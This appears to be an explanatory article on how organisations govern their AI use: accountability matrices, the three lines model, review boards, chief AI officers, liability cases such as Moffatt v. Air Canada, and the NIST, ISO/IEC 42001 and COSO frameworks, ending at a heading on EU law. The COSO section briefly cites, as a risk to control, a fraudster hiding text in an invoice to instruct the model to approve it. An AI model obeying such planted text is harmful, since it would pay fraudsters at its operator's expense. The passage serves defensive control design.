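# AI governance inside organisations: accountability, data quality, cost control and whether internal controls work

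## What does it mean to govern AI inside an organisation?

AI governance inside an organisation is the set of rules, roles and checks that a company or public body uses to direct and limit how it develops and uses artificial intelligence. These determine who may approve a new system, what data staff may put into it, who is accountable when it fails and how much it may cost. "AI governance" also often refers to the laws and treaties that states use to regulate AI, and part of an organisation's internal governance is working out how to meet their requirements.

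Researchers define AI governance inside organisations in slightly different ways. Schneider, Abraham and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance For Businesses*, described it as a structure of rules, practices and processes that keeps a firm's AI in line with the firm's strategy and objectives. Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022), in *Defining organizational AI governance*, found this too narrow because it largely leaves out law and ethics. Their definition adds legal requirements and the organisation's ethical principles, and counts technical tools, such as software that detects bias, as means of governing. The wider definition is more useful, because a system for sorting job applications can serve a firm's objectives and still break discrimination law.

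### Governance, management and compliance

Governing AI means deciding what an organisation wants from it and within what limits, while managing AI means doing the work inside those limits. ISACA, the professional association behind the COBIT framework for governing corporate information technology (IT), makes a similar distinction between a governing body, which weighs the options and sets direction, and managers, who plan, build, run and monitor. A hospital's board, for example, may decide that no AI system can change a patient's medication without a doctor's approval. Managers would then choose the software, train the doctors and check that the approval step works.

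Compliance means meeting legal duties, which is narrower than governance. A hospital can satisfy every data protection rule that applies to a diagnostic system without having decided whether it wants the system or who can switch it off.

An organisation's leaders are responsible for governance. *Appendix A* of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists management, senior leaders and the board of directors as the key people in governance. The OECD (2026) summarises an international standard, ISO/IEC 38507, as guidance for members of governing bodies.

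Mixing up these jobs causes practical problems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two examples from data work. Some organisations appoint stewards to be responsible for data quality in one area but give them no framework to enforce. Others leave database administrators with policy responsibilities that they cannot carry out.

A further worry is that paperwork will crowd out the rest of AI governance. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) favours governing organisations as well as individual models, but warns that the effort can decay into formal compliance. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) goes further, proposing that an organisation may acquire ethics committees, audits and reporting procedures while its real authority over its AI systems weakens, especially if it depends on opaque systems from outside. Nobody has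 measured this effect, but the hypothesis is a good reason to ask whether the person accountable for a system also has the authority, technical access and practical means to intervene in it.

### Risk, appetite and control

*The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the British government's guidance for public bodies, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines it more quantitatively, combining the probability of an event with the size of its consequences.

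Suppose an airline's chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month, one answer in a thousand misstates a refund rule, and each mistake costs the airline $650. The airline can then expect 100 mistakes and a loss of $65,000 a month. This is the inherent risk, which *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's 2025 rulebook for federal agencies, defines as the risk in the absence of any response by management. If the airline adds a measure that stops four in five mistakes, the residual risk is the remaining 20 mistakes, or $13,000 a month.

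Whether $13,000 is acceptable depends on the airline's risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk its leaders have agreed to accept. For example, they might tolerate a few refund errors but refuse to let a chatbot give any advice on whether a passenger with a heart condition may fly.

The arithmetic is hard to apply because, as NIST points out, specialists have not agreed on reliable ways to measure many AI risks, and laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use. If an organisation cannot measure a risk, the risk may still be large.

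A control is any measure that prevents a failure, detects it or limits its damage. For the airline's chatbot:

- A preventive control would be a software rule that passes every refund question to an employee.
- A detective control would be a weekly check in which an employee compares a sample of the chatbot's answers with the actual fare rules.
- A corrective control would be a procedure for taking the chatbot offline after a wrong answer, fixing it and repaying the customers who relied on it.

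*The Orange Book* adds directive controls, such as a policy that tells staff what they may use AI for. GAO recognises only preventive and detective controls, because it treats correction as part of detection. It tells managers to favour prevention where appropriate, because recovering money after a wrong payment is expensive and sometimes impossible. That advice probably applies to AI too, but a preventive control works only against a failure that somebody foresaw, and AI systems often fail in ways that nobody did. Controls can also fall short or create new risks, as *The Orange Book* notes. An employee who checks AI answers, for instance, may stop reading them after approving several hundred correct ones in a row.

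### Developers and deployers

A developer builds an AI system, while a deployer uses one in its own work, often after buying it from someone else. One organisation can be both, for instance when it trains a publicly available model further on a small set of its own data.

Developers and deployers see the risk differently. NIST observes that a developer often does not know how its customers will use a system, and that a deployer may not realise that its use brings dangers the developer did not foresee. The developer may also not share its risk measurements, or may have been willing to accept more risk than the deployer would.

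An organisation remains responsible for how it uses an AI system that another firm developed. GAO's standards for federal agencies say that management stays responsible for the controls over any process it hands to an outside firm, has to understand the controls that the firm operates, and may need to add its own. Applied to AI, this means that an organisation unable to look inside a model still governs everything around it. It chooses the task, the input data, who checks the output and when to stop. It also chose to expose its customers or patients to the system, and they usually have no dealings with the developer.

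A Canadian small-claims case illustrates the principle. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's reply, customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline's policy, on a page linked in the reply, ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that customers have no duty to check one part of a company's website against another, and he awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

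Air Canada gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal did not need any to reach its decision. It based its reasoning on what a company owes its customers, so the reasoning would be much the same whether the airline had built the chatbot or bought it. It is unclear how far other courts would follow a small-claims ruling on negligent misrepresentation.

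### The losses at stake

Harm to people comes first in most accounts. A system can misdiagnose a patient or wrongly reject an applicant, and NIST notes that the people harmed are not always the system's users. A system can also cause harm without malfunctioning. Schneider and colleagues describe how a model trained for the highest overall accuracy, on data with few examples from one racial group, can have a much higher error rate for that group.

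The organisation itself bears legal and security losses. Air Canada's loss was tiny. A firm could also lose out if a competitor ran its own unlabelled images through the firm's public image classifier and used the answers to train a rival service.

Organisations can also waste money on AI systems that staff do not use or that cost more than the work they save. Language models add a running cost, since suppliers commonly bill by the token, a small unit of text. In surveys from 2019 and 2020 that Schneider and colleagues cite, 90% of executives called AI an opportunity critical to their company's success and 10% reported a significant financial gain from it. Those figures predate the chatbots now in most offices, so they are weak evidence about returns today.

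The last loss is easy to miss because it produces no incident. A hospital that rejects a sound diagnostic system leaves some patients undiagnosed, but its incident record stays clean. *The Orange Book* states that public bodies "cannot be risk averse and be successful", and it presents better control as a way to take more risk where that is worthwhile. NIST likewise calls the attempt to remove all risk counterproductive. An organisation can avoid all AI incidents by using no AI, so a count of incidents is little evidence of whether governance works unless it is considered alongside what the organisation gained or gave up.

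### Why AI is harder to govern than ordinary software

A payroll program applies rules that somebody wrote, and a tester can check them one at a time. For systems that learn from data, the guarantees are largely statistical. If a model is right 99 times in 100, nobody can tell from that figure which case it will get wrong, and a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. A good test result is therefore evidence of how often a system errs under certain conditions, and those conditions change. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a system designed for adults that younger people begin to use in somewhat different ways.

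The model may also change. Many deployers use a model that runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can alter it without the deployer installing anything. The results of a test that a bank ran in March may not apply to the model it uses in June. Ordinary procedures for managing software changes offer little protection, because they begin when someone inside the organisation asks for a change.

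Faults do more harm at scale. A chatbot that misreads a refund rule can repeat the error to everyone who asks, whereas a clerk would mislead only the customers at one desk until a colleague noticed. Mäntymäki and colleagues count scalability and greater autonomy among the central benefits of AI, and for the same reason they think accountability is especially important. Failures can also happen quickly, as in 2016, when Microsoft had to shut down its chatbot Tay within hours of release because of its inappropriate output.

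Finally, almost any employee can start using AI. Companies traditionally acquired software through a budget, a contract and an IT department, and somebody could object at each stage, whereas a chatbot needs only a browser. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one organisation was hurrying to write policies after nearly everyone there had started using the tools, a situation summed up as "Wild West externally, internal policies emerging". Use without the organisation's approval or knowledge is called shadow AI. The same interviews suggest that governance depends heavily on the industry. A bank already required human involvement in every AI system, and defence work came with external rules, while business service firms with no such regulator had to devise their own governance.

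### Where the methods come from

Most of the rules and controls that organisations use to govern AI are older than the AI itself. Some come from financial control. In 2002 the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which required stronger internal controls to protect shareholders and the public from accounting errors and fraudulent reports. Graduate School USA's *Legislation, Standards, and Guidance for Auditors* traces the federal rulebook to the 17 principles of COSO, a general internal control framework that GAO adapted for government. Banks have their own rules for checking statistical models.

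The other line of thinking comes from IT governance, which Peter Weill and Jeanne Ross defined in terms of decision rights and accountability, meaning who makes decisions about technology and who answers for the result. Mäntymäki and colleagues treat AI governance as part of IT governance. They see it as only partly overlapping with data governance, which does not usually cover models and algorithms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes how responsibility for data moved from database administrators in the 1990s to chief data officers and compliance staff from about 2005, and to boards and AI governance officers since 2018.

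From the IT literature Schneider and colleagues took a division of governance into three sorts of mechanism:

| Mechanism | What it consists of | Example for an airline's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Roles, reporting lines and authority to decide | One named manager owns the chatbot and may shut it down |
| Procedural | Policies, standards, contracts, testing, monitoring and the handling of problems | Staff test the refund answers before every release |
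| Relational | Communication, training and coordination between groups | The team that sets fares warns the chatbot team before a rule changes |

The division helps identify what an organisation lacks. A company can have a named owner and a thorough test and still publish a chatbot that contradicts the company's website because two departments did not talk. The tribunal did not establish how Air Canada's contradiction arose, but an ordinary lapse like this could explain it.

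*Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) describes AI governance as an hourglass with three layers. Laws, ethical guidelines and public pressure at the top shape the organisation's strategy and values in the middle, which guide the daily handling of each AI system at the bottom. Information also has to travel back up so that leaders know which systems they have.

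For a long time, researchers covered these parts unevenly. Batool, Zowghi and Bano (2024), in *Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 61 studies published up to 2023 and checked whether each specified who governs, what they govern, at what stage and by what means. Five specified all four. Twenty focused on the means and neglected who should be responsible and when, and only eleven identified anyone who should govern.

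## Who may decide about AI, and who answers when it fails?

An organisation that uses an AI system has to settle who may make decisions about it and which person answers for the result. Much of the research leaves these questions open.

### Decision rights over one system

Suppose an insurer wants an assistant for home insurance claims. The assistant runs on a language model from an outside supplier. It reads a customer's forms and photographs, summarises them, and recommends that a claims handler pay the claim, reject it or investigate further. The insurer has to decide who may do each of the following:

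1. Propose the assistant. Any employee may have the idea, but a senior manager should sponsor it and write down what it is for, because otherwise nobody will own it later.
2. Approve it. The approver should be someone who does not profit from the launch, and the approval should cover a stated use, such as claims under £10,000.
3. Change it. The claims department can correct the assistant's instructions itself. Using the assistant for larger claims, or moving to a new model, should need a fresh approval. Otherwise a system approved for burst pipes may end up judging house fires.
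4. Pause it. More people should hold this right than any other. An unnecessary pause delays some claims by a day or two, while a late one may leave hundreds of customers with wrongly rejected claims.
5. Retire it. Somebody has to return the work to staff and keep the records, since customers may dispute a rejection years later.

A responsibility matrix sets out these rights on one page. For each decision it names a single role that answers for the outcome, along with the people who do the work, give advice or need to know. The insurer's might look like this:

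| Decision | Who decides and answers for it | Who does the work | Who advises first | Who hears afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose the assistant | Head of claims | Claims project team | Claims handlers, data protection officer | Risk department |
| Approve it | Chair of the AI review board | Risk department, which examines the tests | Legal and security staff | Board of directors |
| Correct its instructions | Head of claims | IT team | Risk department | Claims handlers |
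| Extend its use or change the model | Chair of the AI review board | IT team | Head of claims, risk department | Board of directors |
| Pause it | Head of claims, or the duty manager in her absence | IT team | Nobody | Risk department, review board |
| Restart it after a pause | Chair of the AI review board | IT team | Head of claims, risk department | Claims handlers |
| Retire it | Head of claims | IT team | Legal staff | Review board, supplier |

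The head of claims owns the assistant. She has the authority to stop it, since the IT team must switch it off when she says so, and she has enough handlers to process claims by hand in the meantime. She also has a duty to stop it under certain conditions. For example, staff re-examine 200 of its recommendations every week, and she must pause it if more than four wrongly favour rejection. This duty prevents her from waiting for a convenient moment while errors mount, and her authority means she doesn't have to persuade the IT team to act.

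Technology executives often seem to be accountable for AI without having full authority over it. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives worldwide, and two-thirds said they are accountable for AI systems they do not fully control. Executives have an obvious incentive to say this, and few have full control over anything, so the figure probably overstates how many would be unable to stop a failing system.

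Even an owner with both has a conflict of interest. The head of claims gains if the assistant makes her department faster and cheaper, while a fine or a scandal would hurt the whole company. Schmitt (2024), in *Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the C-Suite*, argues that this mismatch leads organisations to spend too little on governance compared with deployment. Because of the same mismatch, the matrix lets her pause the assistant on her own but requires someone else's agreement to restart it.

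### The three lines model

Many organisations handle this conflict with the three lines model, which separates the people who take a risk from those who question it and those who independently check the work of both groups. The Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body, published the best-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020.

At the insurer, the claims department is the first line. It runs the assistant and manages its risks, partly by checking the weekly sample. Risk, legal and compliance staff form the second line. They supply expertise that the claims department lacks and challenge its work, perhaps by asking why the sample contains so few flood claims. Internal audit is the third line. It is independent of management and reports to the board of directors. An auditor might review the last six months of samples and find that staff had marked files as checked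 without opening them.

The model has three plausible benefits for AI governance. It can expose gaps, such as when the claims department and the IT team each assume the other is watching for changes to the supplier's AI model. It can reveal controls that exist only on paper. It also gives directors, who mostly work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, a separate source of information. An outside auditor can provide this too, but usually examines the company at a single point in time and may not have access to sensitive projects.

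The critics mostly have banks in mind. Arndorfer and Minto argued in 2015 that first-line staff often have stronger incentives to make profits than to limit risks, and that second-line staff may be too close to them or lack the skill to challenge them. Lack of skill may be a bigger problem with AI, since a compliance officer who knows insurance law well may not know how to test a language model. The risk department also sees only what the claims department chooses to show it. Staff in each line may also take less care because they expect the other two to catch problems.

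There seems to be no good study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% said their organisation followed it, but this is only weak evidence in its favour, because organisations may be copying one another or doing what their regulators expect. There is somewhat better evidence for internal audit on its own. Carcello and colleagues (2020) surveyed 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited and unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk, but their perceptions are much weaker evidence than a count of losses would be.

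### Central, local and hub-based arrangements

The three lines model does not specify how much an organisation should decide centrally. Under a central arrangement, one team or committee approves every system. It can build expertise and treat similar cases alike, but it may be slow and know little about the work. Under a local arrangement, each department decides for itself. This is faster, but departments may duplicate each other's work or accept risks that fall on everyone else. Under a hub-based arrangement, a central team sets common rules, keeps an inventory of the systems in use and handles the riskiest cases, while departments own their systems and monitor them day to day.

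Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, argue for something close to the hub. They interviewed six officials at six German public bodies (three federal, two state and one municipal) about how these bodies oversee digital projects. Separate units or individuals handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and had considerable power, including vetoes. They generally became involved when a project team needed approval, for instance to process a new kind of data, and their oversight ended once they had given it.

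Interviewees often described the relationship as adversarial, and some had reduced the scope of a project before compliance staff could see it. A veto may deter useful projects or reckless ones, and the interviews do not show which happened more often.

One-off approval works poorly for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. An agent that handled citizens' letters might read from one department's database and write to another's hundreds of times a day, too often for a separate compliance unit to keep up. Schmitz and colleagues therefore want the departments that use agents to do more of the continuous oversight, with central coordination. They would keep some oversight central because an agent may influence the judgment of the staff who work with it.

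The evidence for this arrangement is thin. All six officials came from a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated, and they mostly described ordinary digital projects, so the conclusions about agents are largely inference. The officials reported better results where a steering team brought compliance experts into the project. But the extra oversight would fall to employees outside the digital units, who the officials complained had few digital skills and heavy workloads.

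### Review boards

In the insurer's matrix, an AI review board has the power to approve the assistant. To find out how such boards work in practice, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations. The interviews took place between July and September 2023. Eight interviewees had a review board or something similar, and no two sectors ran theirs in the same way:

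| Sector | What the board reviews | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Systems, according to their risk | It only advises |
| Technology | Documentation | It only advises |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote |
| Health | Everything | The co-chairs decide |
| Health | Whatever developers bring to it | It only advises |
| Finance (two boards) | Everything, more closely where the risk is higher | Consensus |

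The two finance boards consisted of model risk officers, who check the statistical models a bank relies on, with data scientists joining as needed. Health boards drew on a wider range of people, such as clinicians, biostatisticians and privacy experts. In finance, a low-risk system could pass review almost instantly and a complex one in two weeks to a month. One health interviewee described a process of more than a year for systems that work with electronic health records.

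Some hospitals and universities have institutional review boards, which protect the people who take part in research. None of the interviewees thought these were enough for AI. The boards generally oversee only research, many data projects are exempt from their review, and the boards are not set up to monitor a system for years after launch.

Hadley and colleagues asked 17 interviewees what makes internal governance succeed, and ten mentioned fitting it into the organisation's existing bodies and methods. A bank that adds AI to its existing model checks, for example, already has the staff and procedures. Six interviewees mentioned support from leaders, which tends to bring money and attention. Six said that enforcing responsibility was difficult, especially where the board could not stop a system. The most common obstacle, which 13 named, was the tension between responsible AI and profit.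 Seven said that colleagues saw governance as losing money because it slowed development.

These are opinions about what helps, from a small group that the researchers chose for its experience. Nobody could say what a successful board would achieve. Some boards counted reviews, approvals or registered tools, and one finance board measured success by the absence of public failures, which could also result from luck or from rejecting everything.

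### The case for and against a chief AI officer

An organisation can also give one executive the power to decide. Four of the 17 interviewees worked in organisations that had done so, and three of those organisations had a review board as well. Interviewees liked the speed and the clear chain of command. They worried that one person would know too little about some areas, have too much work or face a conflict of interest, and that decisions would suffer when that person left.

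Schmitt offers the fullest argument for a dedicated chief AI officer. Earlier technologies such as cloud computing carried out instructions that people had written, so companies could add them to an existing executive's job. An AI system makes judgments that nobody specified in advance, depends on choices made during its training, and may behave differently as the world changes. Deploying one therefore involves the executives for technology, data, strategy and law, each of whom has only part of the authority to decide. The decision then stalls, or whoever moves first makes it. An executive whose whole job is AI could settle disputes among them and would have more time to monitor the systems after deployment.

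The alternative is to extend an existing job, for instance by making the chief data officer responsible for AI. This avoids a dispute between executives over who controls AI, and it uses authority that the executive already has. It is probably enough for an insurer with one AI claims assistant, and Schmitt agrees that companies that make limited use of AI do not need a new executive. He also warns that a chief AI officer without a budget, a seat in top management and formal decision rights may make governance worse by adding one more person with a partial claim to decide.

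That warning matters because the job is spreading quickly. In an updated version of his paper, Schmitt counted 258 organisations with a chief-level AI executive in August 2026, up from 29 in 2022. About half had a dedicated chief AI officer, and the rest had a combined post such as chief data and AI officer. He estimates that the median dedicated officer stays for 37 months, which suggests that the posts are not a passing fashion, although most of the appointments are recent.

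It is less clear that chief AI officers are there to govern. Schmitt searched 141 appointment announcements for keywords and found that 83% mentioned creating value, but only 23% mentioned governance or risk. The 23% may be too high, because he counted keywords anywhere in the text, including passages about the person's career. Job titles do not show what an executive has the authority to decide, and he did not measure whether organisations with a chief AI officer have fewer failures.

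### What executives say about accountability

A large survey suggests that company boards have accepted responsibility for AI risk in general, but responsibility for particular failures is much less settled. IBM commissioned the polling firm Censuswide to question executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Between 14 and 24 September 2026, 3,221 executives took part in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*).

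In IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), 98% of respondents said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, and 26% had a board committee for AI. But respondents disagreed about who answers for harm done by an AI agent. Only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information officer or chief technology officer.

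The 17% shows that organisations differ in whom they hold responsible, but each may still have a clear answer. One insurer may name its head of claims and another its chief risk officer, and both could be right. The 98% may also be less reassuring than it looks, because a board that meets every few weeks can oversee AI risk but cannot switch off a claims assistant at short notice.

Executives also disagreed about who should be legally liable when an AI system causes significant harm. Twenty per cent wanted the deployer and the supplier to share liability in proportion, 14% wanted the supplier to bear it, and 19% thought the question needed regulation that is not yet adequately in place.

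Eight in ten executives in IBM's survey said that an AI incident had reached their board or senior executives in the past year, and 40% of those reported a change to AI governance policy or frameworks in response. Nordqvist points out that the others may have fixed the problem another way, such as by retraining staff or changing the software. He also notes that the survey relied on executives' own accounts and that IBM has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI technology and consulting.

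### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

When many people each contribute a little to a harmful outcome, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Helen Nissenbaum wrote about it in computing in 1996.

Suppose the insurer's assistant recommends rejecting a valid flood claim. The supplier trained the model on few documents about floods, the IT team wrote an ambiguous instruction, the risk department accepted a test with hardly any flood claims, and a handler approved the rejection after 40 seconds. Each of them can blame somebody else. The responsibility matrix partly solves this problem because it makes the head of claims answer for the mistake and correct it, even if she did not cause it.

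When an automated system fails, people may wrongly hold responsible a human who had limited control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this pattern in several high-profile accidents and the media coverage that followed. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

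If a claims handler signs every rejection, the insurer can say that a person made the final decision. But she has little control if she has to get through 150 claims a day and her manager questions her whenever she overrules the AI assistant. Her signature is a fair basis for blaming her only if she has the time, information and freedom to disagree. How many errors she would then catch is a separate question.

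*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the case about the chatbot's wrong advice on bereavement fares, is a useful test of both ideas. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took the airline's defence to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. But it held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Holding the company responsible as a whole dealt with the problem of many hands for the customer, who did not have to show which employee or supplier had made the mistake.

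Responsibility may still have been unclear inside the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The tribunal did not state in its decision who was responsible for the update or who had the authority to pay Moffatt. The dispute went on for another year, until the tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

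Nothing in the decision suggests that any employee became a moral crumple zone. If anyone risked becoming one, it was the customer, whom the airline expected to check the chatbot's answer against its website. Elish's concept is mainly about operators, but a customer has even less control over a chatbot than an operator does.

Most AI failures never reach a court. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined what happened after 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports. It found that knowing who was responsible did not necessarily lead to more accountability. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had recorded a response. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9% of all incidents, compared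 with 29% of those with a recorded response.

With only 48 incidents in the study, the gap between 45% and 33% could easily be chance. The incidents with no known developer or deployer mostly involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or voices), and the recorded responses came from people such as victims, parents and lawmakers. Only five of the 163 reports that the editors had labelled as responses were official statements from a developer or deployer of the kind the label was meant for. The database also cannot show whether a company quietly fixed a fault, so the study does not count against naming an owner inside an organisation.

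Individual cases are more informative, and several show organisations shifting responsibility to others. When a system for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could tailor the system to their own practice. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running AI-generated articles under fake authors' names, said that an outside firm had supplied the articles and assured it that humans wrote them.

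The cases give only mixed support to the idea of a moral crumple zone, in which a human operator, such as a driver, takes the blame when an automated system fails. The database includes 41 Tesla crashes. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, journalists blamed the company and asked why it was allowed to offer a system that it admitted was unfinished. They may have done so because this was the third reported crash of a Tesla on Autopilot into a parked emergency vehicle.

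Richards and colleagues found that large technology companies gave harmed users more substantial responses when a regulator or an existing law applied. Without that pressure, the companies offered little more than a statement or did not respond at all. Public bodies could also be slow to respond. Detroit police changed how they use facial recognition only after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

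## What do control frameworks ask for, and do organisations do it?

Once an organisation has decided who owns an AI system, the owner needs to know what to check. Control frameworks are published lists of the policies, checks and records an organisation should have. Three prominent ones for AI are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and COSO's guidance on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). COSO is the committee behind the internal control principles that GAO adapted for the US government.

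One example can show how all three work. Suppose a manufacturer receives 20,000 supplier invoices a month. An AI system running on an outside vendor's model compares each invoice with the purchase order and delivery record, and gives the match a confidence score from 0 to 100. If the score is at least 95, the system posts the invoice to the company's accounts and the company pays it. The system posts 16,000 invoices a month this way, and staff handle the other 4,000. The company could pay the wrong amount, pay twice or pay a fraudster.

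### NIST's four functions

NIST published its voluntary framework in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions, which contain 72 more specific outcomes.

- **Govern** covers the whole organisation. The manufacturer would make the head of accounts payable the owner of the system, enter it in an inventory, train the staff who use it and decide how to deal with the supplier.
- **Map** means working out what the system is for and whom it could affect. The manufacturer might learn that many small suppliers send poor scans, and that a late payment could leave them unable to pay their own staff. It would then decide whether to go ahead.
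- **Measure** means testing the system before launch and during use.
- **Manage** means acting on the results. The manufacturer could send all scanned invoices to staff, insure against some losses, accept the remaining errors or switch the system off.

It is hard to estimate errors precisely from a small sample. If staff check 400 of the 16,000 automatic postings and find two errors, the best estimate is 80 errors a month, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to about 290. NIST asks organisations to report this kind of uncertainty along with the result.

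NIST's framework doesn't set an acceptable error rate, because NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. NIST also doesn't issue certificates, so a company that claims to follow the framework may have worked through all 72 outcomes or only a few.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to handle its AI. The organisation first decides which of its activities the system covers. Its leaders then adopt a policy and assign responsibilities, and staff assess the risks, carry out the controls, audit the results and correct any problems.

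An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data, record-keeping and suppliers. The organisation states in writing which controls it uses and why it left out the others. The manufacturer would also have to assess how the invoice system could affect people outside the company, including the small suppliers. If an internal audit found that nobody had reviewed the error samples since June, managers would have to find out why and fix the cause.

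An organisation can pay an independent certification body to check all this. The auditors read documents, interview staff and look at a sample of records. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditors typically return every year.

A certificate is good evidence that the routines exist and that someone outside the company has seen them working, but much weaker evidence about any particular AI system. The auditors do not establish that the invoice system is accurate, and the certificate may not cover the finance department if the company left it out of scope.

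Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, compare ISO/IEC 42001 to ISO 9001, under which a company can have its quality management certified without any rule about what a given product must do. The start-up they studied already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but its task list after the study included telling its own developers about the risk management process behind that certificate.

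### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO, which five American accounting and finance associations sponsor, published its guidance in February 2026. Emett, Eulerich and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, keep the five components of COSO's existing framework and apply each to generative AI. For the manufacturer, they would mean roughly the following:

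1. **Control environment.** The system has a named owner with the authority to change it, and staff know what data they may put into it.
2. **Risk assessment.** The company considers errors, fraud and change. A fraudster might hide text in an invoice that instructs the model to approve it, and the supplier might replace the model without much notice.
3. **Control activities.** The system posts only above a tested confidence score, and the person who sets the score is not the person who reviews the results.
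4. **Information and communication.** The company records which version of the model posted each invoice, and tells staff about the system's known weaknesses.
5. **Monitoring.** Staff track errors and reversed payments, and test the system again after each update.

The guidance also sorts uses of generative AI into eight capability types, according to what the system does. Product names change quickly, and one product may do several things that fail in different ways. An invoice process could eventually involve all eight:

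| Capability type | Use in the invoice process | What could go wrong | A suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Reads the amount and bank details | Misreads a poor scan | Staff check fields with low confidence scores |
| Data transformation and integration | Converts invoices into one format | Drops a tax field without anyone noticing | Compare totals before and after |
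| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matches and posts invoices | Posts a wrong match | Send doubtful matches to staff |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Sends exceptions to reviewers | Asks someone to review their own work | Simulate new routing rules first |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Predicts next month's payments | Uses outdated payment terms | Compare forecasts with results |
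| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Looks for duplicate invoices | Raises so many alerts that staff ignore them | Re-test its accuracy regularly |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Summarises supplier contracts | Leaves out a recent amendment | Require references to the source |
| Human–AI collaboration | Answers staff questions in a chat | Reveals confidential prices | Filter outputs and train users |

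Emett and colleagues' central idea is to treat a system's outputs as "claims requiring validation" rather than facts. If the system reports that an invoice matches an order, someone or something else should be able to check that against the order. Emett and colleagues want the amount of human checking to depend on the risk, so £40 stationery invoices may need only occasional sampling.

This matters especially when a company relies on AI for its financial statements. If a manager approves a batch of postings after looking only at the system's own report, the company is relying on the AI. The guidance then calls for the same standard of evidence as for other financial reporting controls, including a record of the prompt, the settings and the model version. If an employee instead repeats the matching on a sample and documents the result, the company has independent evidence and can keep less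 extensive records about the AI, even though the manager's approval may look the same.

Another option is to have a second model check the first. This is cheap and would probably catch many random errors, but both models may misread an unusual invoice in the same way.

The guidance also warns of "threshold creep", in which a company gradually lets the system do more. Suppose the manufacturer lowers the required score from 95 to 90. The system then posts another 2,500 invoices a month, which saves staff 125 hours if each takes three minutes. But these are the harder cases, and if 4% of them are wrong, monthly errors rise from 80 to 180, while automatic postings rise by 16%. Emett and colleagues would require more than one person to approve such a change, and a sample check afterwards to confirm accuracy.

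In one of their cases, an accounting team used AI to record expected expenses before the bills arrived. A supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, and the model stopped recording the monthly expense. Staff caught the error during the usual month-end comparison of actual and expected figures, which didn't involve AI. Such cases illustrate the advice well, but the guidance does not compare error rates at companies that follow it with those at companies that don't.

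NIST's framework is the broadest of the three and covers people outside the organisation most fully. ISO/IEC 42001 adds routines that an outsider can certify. COSO's guidance is the most useful for deciding what happens to a particular invoice, but it mostly concerns the organisation's own operations, reporting and compliance. None of them sets a limit that would show whether the manufacturer's 80 errors a month is too many, so a company could follow all three and still tolerate a poor system.

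### What EU law requires of deployers

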